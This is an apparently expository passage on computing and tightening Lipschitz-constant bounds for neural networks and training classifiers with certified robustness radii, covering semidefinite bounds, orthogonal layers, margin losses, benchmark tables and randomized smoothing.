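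Any multipliers that satisfy the matrix condition prove a valid bound, so a faster method need not find the best ones. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, build on their earlier algorithm ECLipsE, which chooses the multipliers one layer at a time. ECLipsE passes from each layer to the next a matrix describing how far changes in the input may have stretched in each direction, whereas the product bound passes only a single number. In the earlier example, where two layers undo each other's stretching and the product bound is 9, this approach gives the true constant of 1, even with a ReLU between the layers. The improvement depends on this matrix, since Ul Abdeen and colleagues prove that solving a completely independent problem for each layer only gives back the spectral norms.

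Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, compare the successors of LipSDP for use in control systems that contain neural networks:

| Method | How it finds the multipliers | Cost | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipSDP | One large semidefinite program | Time and memory rise quickly with depth | Often tight |
| EP-LipSDP | An equivalent eigenvalue problem, solved with gradient-type methods | Much less memory than LipSDP | Same optimum as LipSDP |
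| ECLipsE | One small semidefinite program per layer | Time grows linearly with depth, memory does not grow | Nearly as tight as LipSDP |
| ECLipsE-Fast | A formula for each layer | Little more than computing spectral norms | Looser than ECLipsE |

Newer variants of ECLipsE-Fast replace its formula with others that often give tighter bounds at a similar cost.

Kuang and colleagues measured the gain on a small trained MNIST classifier with three layers of width 100. The product bound was 26.78. Searching for the best scaling took 31 seconds and reduced it to 21.94, while ECLipsE took 4 minutes 46 seconds and reached 17.88. Scaling alone therefore gave more than half of the improvement. Replacing 26.78 with 17.88 makes every certified radius about 50% larger, which is useful but not nearly enough for a radius that is a thousand times too small.

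Semidefinite methods of this kind ignore the biases, the constants that a network adds before each activation. In the two-neuron example, the true constant is 1 because both neurons switch on at the same input. Changing the function to ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x − 1) makes the first neuron switch on before the second, and the slope between 0 and 1 is 2. LipSDP uses only the weights, which are the same in both networks, so its bound of 2 is exact for the second network and twice the true constant for the first. Kuang and colleagues construct networks for which this ambiguity grows in proportion to the width of the layer. In a deep network, these factors can multiply across layers.

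The loss can even be infinite. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that computes y = ReLU(1000x) followed by one that computes ReLU(−1000y). Since y is never negative, the second neuron always outputs zero and the true constant is 0, but the product bound is a million. LipSDP cannot improve on this because its bound holds for every activation function with slopes between 0 and 1. These include the identity function, with which the two neurons would multiply x by −1,000,000.

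### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope of any piece. This can be hard to compute because there can be so many pieces. Consider a network with one hidden layer whose output is the sum of its hidden neurons. At any input, some neurons are on and the rest are off, and the gradient is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on. If the weight vectors are linearly independent, every combination of on and off occurs at some input, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ combinations. The Lipschitz constant is then the length of the longest vector that is a sum of some of the weight vectors.

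Scaman and Virmaux used this to prove that computing the constant is NP-hard, even for a network with a single hidden layer. The squared length of the sum is a convex quadratic function of the on-off choices, and maximizing such a function over a cube was already known to be NP-hard. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute the exact constant of every ReLU network in polynomial time. This does not rule out good upper bounds, or exact answers for particular networks.

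SeqLip reduces the search by splitting each weight matrix in two and handling each activation layer separately. It can try every combination for layers of up to about 20 neurons. For larger layers it uses gradient ascent, which may miss the maximum, so the result is no longer a sound bound. The shortfall was at most 1% in the cases that could be checked. For AlexNet, the gradient-ascent version gave 5.45 × 10⁶, about a seventh of the product bound.

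### Exact and local computation

Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis published a method in 2020 that computes the exact constant of a ReLU network over a chosen region of inputs. They write the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which 0-or-1 variables represent whether each neuron is on or off, and the constraints exclude combinations that no input in the region can produce. The constraints include the biases, so the method can distinguish between the two versions of the two-neuron example. The running time can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The method works in the maximum and l₁ norms, so its constants cannot go directly into the Euclidean formula.

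The Lipschitz constant is easier to bound over a small region because many neurons cannot change state there. For inputs between 2 and 4, both neurons of f(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) are always on, so the function is a straight line with slope 1 and no search is necessary. For inputs between −0.5 and 0.5, both neurons can switch, so a method that treats their slopes separately again gives a bound of 2.

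Xu and Sivaranjani apply this reasoning layer by layer in their 2025 algorithms. For a ball around a given input, they first bound how far the input to each neuron can move. If this range is entirely positive, the ReLU's slope is 1 throughout the ball, and if it is entirely negative, the slope is 0. They use these tighter slope bounds to bound the ranges in the next layer, and so on. When every slope in a layer is fixed, the layer is linear and the algorithm merges it with the next. As the ball shrinks, their bound approaches the length of the gradient at the ball's centre, which is the smallest value any sound local bound could have.

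They compared 13 algorithms on 20 randomly generated ReLU networks, with 5 to 25 layers of 10 to 60 neurons, five inputs and two outputs. LipSDP, the related method GLipSDP, and the most flexible of their own local algorithms gave the tightest bounds. The running time of that local algorithm increased only linearly with depth. These networks had random weights and very few inputs, so the comparison is better evidence about speed than about how tight the bounds would be for a trained image classifier.

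Unlike a global bound, a local bound must be computed separately for each anchor. If each local bound took as long as the 4 minutes 46 seconds that ECLipsE needed for the MNIST network, covering all 60,000 training images would take about 200 days on one machine. Formula-based local bounds are faster but looser. Test points that have shifted far from the training data also need large balls, where fewer neurons are fixed and the local bound loses its advantage.

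### Estimates from sampled gradients

A much simpler approach is to calculate the gradient at many inputs and take the largest norm. The result is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, because the steepest point may not be in the sample. Dividing a margin by an underestimate gives a radius that is too large, so a sampled estimate cannot certify a radius.

For example, the function ReLU(1000(x − 0.5)) − ReLU(1000(x − 0.501)) is 0 up to 0.5, rises to 1 at 0.501, and stays there. Its Lipschitz constant is 1,000. About 90% of the time, a hundred random inputs between 0 and 1 all miss the ramp, so every sampled gradient is zero and the estimated radius is infinite.

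CLEVER, a robustness score that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, tries to correct for what the sample misses. It takes the largest gradient from each of many batches of random points near an input and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The upper end of that distribution is the estimate of the steepest slope, and the score is the margin divided by this estimate. Ian Goodfellow objected the same year that CLEVER only estimates a bound and does not prove one. He pointed to gradient masking, in which a network has tiny or zero gradients almost everywhere although its output still changes. If a network begins by rounding each pixel to a few levels, its gradient is zero at almost every input. CLEVER then gives it the largest possible score, although moving one pixel across a rounding threshold may change the decision. Such a network has no finite Lipschitz constant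 and falls outside CLEVER's theory, but a narrow ramp like the one above can cause the same error.

Lower bounds are still useful for judging upper bounds. If a sampled gradient has length 100, any sound global bound must be at least 100, however much computation is used.

### How large the gaps are on trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux trained networks of different depths and compared the product bound with SeqLip and with the steepest slope they could find. Some of the networks had only two inputs, so a fine grid over the input space could locate the steepest slope quite accurately. The others were convolutional networks for MNIST, where they had to rely on a random search. That search had found slopes well below the grid's in the deepest of the two-input networks.

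| Network | Product bound | SeqLip | Steepest slope found | Product divided by slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, 4 layers | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 |
| Two inputs, 10 layers | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,100 |
| MNIST convolutional, 4 layers | 174 | 86 | 25.5 | 7 |
| MNIST convolutional, 10 layers | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 | 42,000 |

Going from four layers to ten made the two-input networks less than three times as steep but made the product bound almost 600 times as large. SeqLip helped more in deeper networks, but it closed only a small part of the gap.

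The gap is much wider for larger networks. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed upper and lower bounds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The product bound was about 10²⁷ before training. By the end of training it was some 40 orders of magnitude above the lower bound, the largest gradient in a sample of 200,000 images, and so was far too loose to give a useful certificate. The lower bound is also slow to compute, since evaluating the gradients on all the training images at one point in training would take almost as much computation as the training itself.

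Khromov and Singh argue that the true constant near the data is much closer to the sampled value than to the product bound. On a problem with two inputs and three classes, the largest gradient norm at a training point was about 136. Sampling a million points across the whole input space raised this only to 144, while the product bound was 389. They explain that a classifier is steepest near its decision boundaries, and that training points often lie close to them. On ImageNet, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest gradients for a smaller network, ResNet-18, and measured the gradient at a million mixtures of these images. The distribution of gradient norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of 2.

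They also tried inputs from a different distribution, though only for MNIST1D, a small artificial dataset, and this barely raised the estimate. That is mildly encouraging for a classifier under distribution shift, but the estimate comes from sampled inputs, and the network could still be much steeper at an input the sample missed.

Training makes networks steeper. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 neurons, the largest sampled gradient grew 63-fold during training and the product bound grew 66-fold. Steepness also depends on network size. When Khromov and Singh trained wider and wider convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, both the sampled gradients and the product bound rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training data, and then fell.

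Even a perfect method would give small certificates for many ordinary networks. On one image, the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues tested had a margin of 10.2, which fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The margin therefore fell by about 146 per unit on average, and any sound bound on its slope must be at least that large. No sound method can certify a radius above 0.07 for this image, because the decision changes at that distance. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading a change of that size evenly over all 3,072 input values alters each by about 0.0013, or a third of one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Tighter bounds can bring the certificate closer to the true distance to the decision boundary, but only changing the network can increase that distance.

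### Attention has no global constant

The bounds so far apply to networks of linear layers, convolutions and simple activation functions. Transformers also use attention, which works on a sequence of vectors called tokens, each representing a piece of the input such as a patch of an image. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, after some linear transformations. The weights come from a softmax of the dot products between tokens, so both the weights and the vectors being averaged depend on the input.

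To see why this is a problem, leave out the linear transformations and take three tokens that are single numbers: 0, t and −t. The dot products of the first token with all three are zero, so the weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first token increases slightly from 0, its dot product with t goes up and its dot product with −t goes down. The average moves towards t, at an initial rate of

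(1 + 2t²)/3

per unit of change in the token. This is 67 for t = 10 and about 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be any number, no finite constant covers all inputs. As Brau and colleagues recount, Hyunjik Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant in any l_p norm. Khromov and Singh could therefore report only sampled gradients for their vision transformer.

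Limiting the size of the tokens bounds t, which makes the constant finite. Real images have bounded pixel values, so a typical transformer with smooth layers does have a finite constant on them in principle. But the bound for each attention layer grows with the square of the token size, and the bounds must be multiplied across layers. Twelve attention layers with a constant of 67 each would have a product bound of about 10²², before counting the rest of the network. Layer normalization, which transformers use to keep tokens at a similar scale, can also greatly magnify small changes when a token's entries are almost equal, because it divides by their spread.

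Other researchers have changed the attention layer. Kim and colleagues made it Lipschitz by replacing the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, but the bound gets worse as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer, a 2023 vision transformer, instead uses a scaled cosine similarity, a different normalization, and weighted residual connections. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable in size to those of convolutional networks, and consider these changes better suited to stabilizing training.

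Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures*, instead add a training penalty on how far each step moves the tokens. They prove that the difference between two outputs is at most C times the difference between the inputs plus C′ times the difference between the target outputs. This bound cannot supply the constant in a certificate, because it holds for an ideal solution of the training problem rather than for the weights that training produces, and because it depends on the target outputs, which are unknown for a new test point.

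A transformer encoder can still serve as the feature map of a classifier with a guarantee, because the pairwise radius in feature space depends only on the linear head. One can run the encoder on a new photograph and check whether its features lie within that radius of an anchor's. But without a usable Lipschitz bound for the encoder, there is no certified distance between the photographs. The guarantee then covers only photographs checked in this way, with no assurance that it would still hold for a slightly brighter or noisier version of one of them.

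## Training a network so that its guaranteed distances are useful

An ordinary network's decision boundary is often very close to the data, so useful certified radii depend on how the network is trained. Training has to keep the Lipschitz constant small and known, and it has to produce large margins. If a network has a constant of 1 but margins near zero, its certificates are valid, but the radii are too small to be useful.

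Three common ways to control the Lipschitz constant are to add a penalty to the training loss, to build layers that never stretch distances whatever their parameter values, and to restrict each training step so that the weight matrices stay orthogonal. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, the identity matrix. It then preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. Layers also need to avoid shrinking distances, because if each of ten layers halved distances in the direction that separates two classes, the margin would shrink about a thousandfold while the bound on the constant might still be 1.

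### Penalising the constant

Parseval networks, which Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add the penalty

(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖²

for each weight matrix W. The squared norm here is the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on it, with β and the learning rate both equal to ½, replaces W with

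W (I + ½ (I − WᵀW))

Each orthogonalization step changes every singular value s of the weight matrix W to s(3 − s²)/2, so a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. There is usually time for only a few steps after each weight update, and every update on the classification loss moves W away from orthogonality again, so the singular values end up close to 1 but not exactly 1. If each of twenty layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the product is 2.65, and a guaranteed distance that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 may be too large by that factor.

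Kuang and colleagues penalise the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. They add μ times the product to the loss, and from time to time multiply μ by the ratio of the current product to the target constant, so μ doubles if the product is twice the target. They argue that this penalty makes the product bound, which is very loose for ordinary networks, tight. Many different weights compute the same function, and the penalty favours the ones with the smallest product. For example, two identity layers have a product of 1 and compute the same function as the earlier pair of layers that undo each other's stretching, whose product is 9.

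Kuang and colleagues prove that, for networks without activation functions whose layers multiply to the identity, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is smallest exactly when it equals the network's true constant. For networks with activation functions, the evidence is experimental. Leino and colleagues trained networks with a loss that contains this product. Their CIFAR-10 network had a bound of 15.8, and they showed that its true constant was at least 11.0. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figures were 12.5 and 5.9. For ordinary ten-layer networks, the product had been thousands of times larger than the steepest slope anyone could find.

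Kuang and colleagues also replaced ReLU with an activation that outputs both the cosine and the sine of its input. The squares of the two slopes always sum to 1, so the activation never flattens out. On MNIST, their penalty with this activation reached a lower training loss than four architectures with built-in limits for seven of ten target constants between 10 and 100. With ordinary ReLU, the same penalty did worse than three of those four architectures at the tightest target. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target. The experiment therefore shows that the simple bound is good enough to train with, but it doesn't show that the bound gives larger radii.

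### Layers that cannot stretch distances

A penalty leaves the optimiser free to break the limit. The alternative is to let it adjust unrestricted parameters and to compute the weight matrix from them with a formula that always gives an allowed matrix. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

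where V is any matrix with fewer columns than rows and linearly independent columns. The matrix V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ projects a vector onto the directions that the columns of V span. Subtracting the projection twice reverses the part of the vector that lies in those directions and leaves the rest alone, so the length stays the same. For example, if V is the single column (1, 2), then W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). Both rows have length 1 and they are at right angles, as orthogonality requires. If V were square, the formula would always give −I and the layer could learn nothing.

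One such layer can only reflect, so it can't represent every orthogonal matrix. Rotating the plane by 30 degrees, for example, takes two layers. Lai and colleagues found that deep networks of these layers still perform about as well as networks with more general layers.

For convolutions, they first apply a Fourier transform to the image and the filter. A convolution that wraps around at the image edges then becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and they apply the formula to each of these matrices. The transform also preserves length, up to a fixed scale, so the whole layer is orthogonal. But every layer needs two Fourier transforms and complex arithmetic, even after training. Some earlier orthogonal layers use iterative approximations instead, but Lai and colleagues say these may leave a layer slightly above the limit.

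The same idea can fix residual blocks, for which the rule for sums gives a constant of at least 1 whatever the branch does. The convex potential layer, which Laurent Meunier and colleagues proposed in 2022, computes

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. With a single weight of 1 and no bias, this is x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x| and has a constant of 1. The rule for sums would give 1 + 2 = 3.

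### Training steps that keep the weights orthogonal

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, start with orthogonal matrices and change the update rule instead of the layer. Let X be a weight matrix and G the gradient of the loss with respect to X. An ordinary step subtracts a multiple of G, which generally destroys orthogonality. LipNeXt keeps only the part of the gradient that rotates X,

A = ½ (XᵀG − GᵀX)

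and replaces X with X exp(−sA), where s is the step size and exp is the matrix exponential. Because Aᵀ = −A, the exponential is always orthogonal, and so is the new X.

Suppose X is the identity and G has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1). Then A has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a step of 0.1 rotates X by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. An ordinary gradient step of the same size gives a matrix that stretches some vectors by a factor of 1.006 and shrinks others to 0.81 of their length.

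The matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, but large models train with small steps, so LipNeXt can approximate it with the first few terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + …, where A now stands for the scaled step. This adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. The small approximation errors accumulate, so once per pass through the training data the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one.

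Brau and colleagues know of no such update that works directly on a convolution's filters, and LipNeXt has no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

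### Sorting instead of ReLU

ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, but it discards information by turning every negative number into zero. This does little harm in an ordinary network, because later layers can scale the signal back up, but layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1 cannot do this.

Limiting weight vectors to length 1 can reduce the slope of the function a ReLU network computes. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where the incoming weights (1, −1) and the outgoing weights (1, 1) both have length √2. Scaling both to length 1 gives |x|/2, which has half the slope. GroupSort, an activation that Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse introduced in 2019, divides the neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so the vector they form keeps its length. With groups of two and incoming weights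 (1/√2, −1/√2), the sorted pair is |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and outgoing weights of (1/√2, −1/√2) turn it into exactly |x|.

Leino and colleagues report that sorting in pairs improved their networks substantially over ReLU. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of a fixed share of the neurons, which can express the same functions as sorting in pairs when the share is one half. The choice between these two matters less, changing certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about half a point. ReLU is not ruled out, however. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Davide Murari and colleagues that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

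### Making the margins larger

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does little to increase the margin once an example is on the right side of the boundary. Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, makes the loss harder to reduce by subtracting √2 × L × ε from the score of the correct class before computing the loss. This quantity is the most that the gap between two scores can shrink within a distance ε.

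In the running example, the scores are 4 and 0.5, and L is 2. Cross-entropy on these scores is 0.03, so the example hardly affects training. For ε = 1, the offset is 2.83, which lowers the correct class's score to 1.17 and raises the loss to 0.41. Training can reduce this loss by raising the margin or lowering L.

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, has a similar effect because it trains with the extra output described earlier as a class that is never correct. Cross-entropy then penalises every example that is misclassified or lacks a certified radius of ε. Leino and colleagues also tried adding a penalty to the ordinary cross-entropy for the difference between the network's probabilities with and without the extra class. The weight on this penalty sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. In 2021 their network reached 77.0% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) on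 CIFAR-10. Its certified robust accuracy at a radius of 36/255 was 58.4%, about 7 points above the best earlier deterministic method. Other researchers later found errors in GloRo's published code that could make its certificates false.

A network with a limited Lipschitz constant cannot have large margins on every example. Lai and colleagues argue that such networks have limited capacity, and that simply rewarding margin in the loss can let a few examples dominate the gradient. Their annealing loss puts less weight on examples whose margins are already large, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

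The temperature of the loss has a similar effect. Cross-entropy at temperature t divides all scores by t before the softmax. With two classes and a margin M, an example's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(M/t)). At t = 1, this factor is 0.48 for a margin of 0.1 and 0.38 for a margin of 0.5, so the safer example affects training almost as much as the doubtful one. At t = 1/32, the factors fall to 0.04 and about one ten-millionth, while a misclassified example with a margin of −0.1 has a factor of 0.96. Raising the temperature therefore shifts training from correcting mistakes to enlarging the average margin.

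Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that dividing the scores by the temperature t is the same as multiplying the network's Lipschitz constant by 1/t, so the temperature and the constant are one setting. They measured its effect by training the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with a temperature of 1 and different limits on the constant. The last column of the table gives the accuracy under AutoAttack, a strong attack that could change each image by a distance of up to 0.5.

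| Limit on the constant | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 (0.14) | Accuracy under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| LiST, offset 0 | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% |

A limit of 1 is too strict at this temperature because the network loses so much accuracy that its certified accuracy suffers too. With a limit of 128, almost no images are certified, yet the attack failed on about a third of all images at a distance more than three times as large, so those images are robust but the bound is too loose to prove it.

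LiST chooses the limit automatically. After each pass through the data, it finds the temperature T that makes the predicted probabilities match the observed accuracy on held-out images, then divides the limit by T. Starting points from 0.01 to 10 all led to about the same limit, roughly 35 on CIFAR-10. The resulting probabilities were off by 0.8 percentage points on average, against 4.7 for an ordinary network. This limit suits someone who needs reliable probabilities, but it doesn't favour large radii. To get larger radii, Chiron and colleagues use an offset in the loss, as in Lipschitz-margin training. The certified figure for an offset of 0 is uncertain, since another table in the paper gives 25.8% for what appears to be the same setting.

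### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The next table shows certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the three usual distances. The smallest, 36/255, corresponds to changing every pixel value by less than one brightness level. The table includes the 2021 network only to show the trend.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) |
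|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley layers (2021) | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRO layers (2025) | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

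BRONet is the network Lai and colleagues built from their layers. The generated images come from a diffusion model and help more than a better architecture does. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at the smallest distance and from 43.3% to 54.9% at the largest. Without them, quadrupling the size of LipNeXt improved clean accuracy but reduced certified accuracy at the two larger distances, a form of overfitting.

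On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for each distance, so each certified figure comes with its own clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated training images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
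| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

LipNeXt's certified accuracy is about 8 points higher than LiResNet's at a distance of 1. At 36/255, it is only half a point higher than that of a BRONet with less than a twentieth of the parameters, though that BRONet was trained with the generated images. The gains from scaling had not levelled off in a smaller test on 400 of the classes, where widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

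### Does the constraint cost accuracy?

The 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 57.0% clean accuracy when trained for the small distance and 41.0% when trained for the large one, so accuracy and radius trade off in practice. Béthune and colleagues argue that this is not because networks with a constant of 1 are less expressive. An ordinary network can be rescaled to have a constant of 1 without changing its decisions. They also prove that for any two-class classifier whose classes form closed sets, some function with a constant of 1 gives the same decisions. The constraint limits how steeply the score changes but not the shape of the boundary. They trained a network with a constant of 1 to reproduce a snowflake-shaped boundary that is almost a fractal, and proved that such a network can separate two classes without error if the classes are some positive distance apart.

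They blame the low accuracy of earlier networks partly on the default temperature of 1. With an adjusted loss, a small convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. Chiron and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Loosening their limit on the constant, which is equivalent to lowering the temperature, raised accuracy from 63.1% to 88.6%.

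An accurate classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can still have small margins. If a cat and a dog photograph are 0.2 apart, no classifier can label both correctly and certify more than 0.1 around each. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured such distances in standard image datasets and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic", because the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to achieve both. The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, and the paper acknowledges that they don't imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution. Even if a good classifier exists, training has to find it from a limited number of examples.

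Training data may be the tighter limit. Béthune and colleagues found that a network trained at a lower temperature needs more examples before its test accuracy catches up with its training accuracy. According to Brau and colleagues, Bernd Prach and Christoph Lampert found in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. At that rate, raising certified accuracy from 45% to 75% would take six doublings, from 50,000 images to 3.2 million. Generated images can supply some of this data, but each further 5-point gain would need twice as many new images as the one before.

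### Randomized smoothing

Instead of constraining a network, one can average its answers over random noise. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter showed in 2019 that the smoothed answer cannot change within the distance

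(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B))

where Ψ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Ψ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Ψ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

The formula is a Lipschitz margin guarantee in another form. Suppose the ordinary classifier has a flat boundary at a distance d from the input. Noise then leaves the input on the same side with probability Ψ(d/σ), and applying Ψ⁻¹ to that probability gives d/σ, a score that changes by 1 for every σ of distance. Hadi Salman and colleagues proved that no classifier can make this score change faster, so its Lipschitz constant is 1/σ, which depends only on the noise. The gap between two such scores changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by 2/σ gives the radius.

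The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It is also only probabilistic, because p_A can't be computed exactly and has to be estimated from samples. If the original classifier gives 1,000 noisy copies the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.993, which certifies a radius of about 2.5σ. If it gives 100,000 copies the same label, the radius rises to only 3.8σ. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

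Randomized smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, according to Hu and colleagues. They note that published evaluations usually cover at most 1,000 test images and keep the rate of false certificates below 0.1%. They consider that rate too high for security-critical uses, since it could mean up to 1,000 false certificates per million images. Leino and colleagues certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 0.4 seconds with GloRo, while smoothing took more than ten hours. Smoothing certified more images at a distance of 36/255, 64.2% against 58.4%, but that comparison is from 2021, and the constrained networks of 2025 and 2026 are well above both figures.

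*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that makes certification almost ten times faster by calculating how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network around the input. The guaranteed distances therefore depend on how well the approximation matches the network. The paper reports 84.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l₁ distance of 0.5, against 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison.

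### Constraining only the head

The networks in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tables have constraints on every layer. One could instead freeze a large pretrained encoder and train only a head on its features. There seem to be no published certified accuracies for this approach, so the comparison has to rely mostly on the formulas.

A linear head needs no special layers because its pairwise radius is already the exact distance to the boundary in feature space. Training only has to make that distance large, for example by using ε times the length of the weight difference as the offset in the loss. The encoder runs once on each training image, after which training the head takes little computation. A head with several layers can use the orthogonal layers and sorting described above.

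If two training images of different classes have frozen features a distance D apart, no head can classify both correctly and certify a radius of more than D/2 around each. Training the whole network could move those features apart, but a feature map with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can never put two images further apart than they are as pixels. An ordinary encoder has no such limit, so it can widely separate two similar-looking animals, which helps accuracy, but it can also send two nearly identical images to distant features.

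With a frozen encoder, the guarantee covers only images whose features someone has checked, as in the transformer example. An attacker might need only a tiny change to a dog photograph to move its features inside the radius of a cat anchor, and the head would then be guaranteed to answer "cat". If the feature map had a Lipschitz constant of 1, the attacker would have to change the photograph by at least as much as its features have to move.

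Smoothing can add a guaranteed radius in pixel space to a frozen encoder, since it works with any classifier, including transformers that have no usable Lipschitz constant. It requires running a large model thousands of times for each image. For changes in lighting or equipment, a radius in feature space looks more promising than a radius of 0.14 in pixel space, provided that the encoder maps images of the same thing to nearby features.

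## Checking that the computed guarantee is sound

The formulas for the certified radius are proved for exact arithmetic, but a computer program has to evaluate them. The program may stop an approximation too early, contain a bug, or round a number in the wrong direction. Any of these can produce a false certificate, where some input inside the reported radius is classified differently. The radius is the margin divided by the Lipschitz constant, so an error is dangerous when it makes the constant too small or the margin too large.

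### Approaching the constant from below or above

The power method, described earlier, approaches a layer's spectral norm from below. For example, the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (0, 2) has spectral norm 3. If the random starting vector is (0.1, 1), M stretches it by a factor of only 2.01. Each step multiplies the first entry by 9 and the second by 4, so over several steps the vector turns towards the direction that M stretches most.

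Suppose M is a network's feature map and the gap between the two class scores equals the first feature. At the input (1, 0) the gap is 3, and it reaches zero at a distance of 1. After one step, the power method's estimate is 2.06, which gives a radius of 3/2.06 ≈ 1.46. This radius is unsound because the input (−0.2, 0) is only 1.2 away and gets the other class.

*Gram iteration* approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value. Replacing M with MᵀM squares every singular value, which makes the largest one dominate the sum, and taking a square root at the end undoes the squaring. For the example, MᵀM has 9 and 4 on its diagonal and a Frobenius norm of 9.85, whose square root is 3.14. Another round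 gives 3.01.

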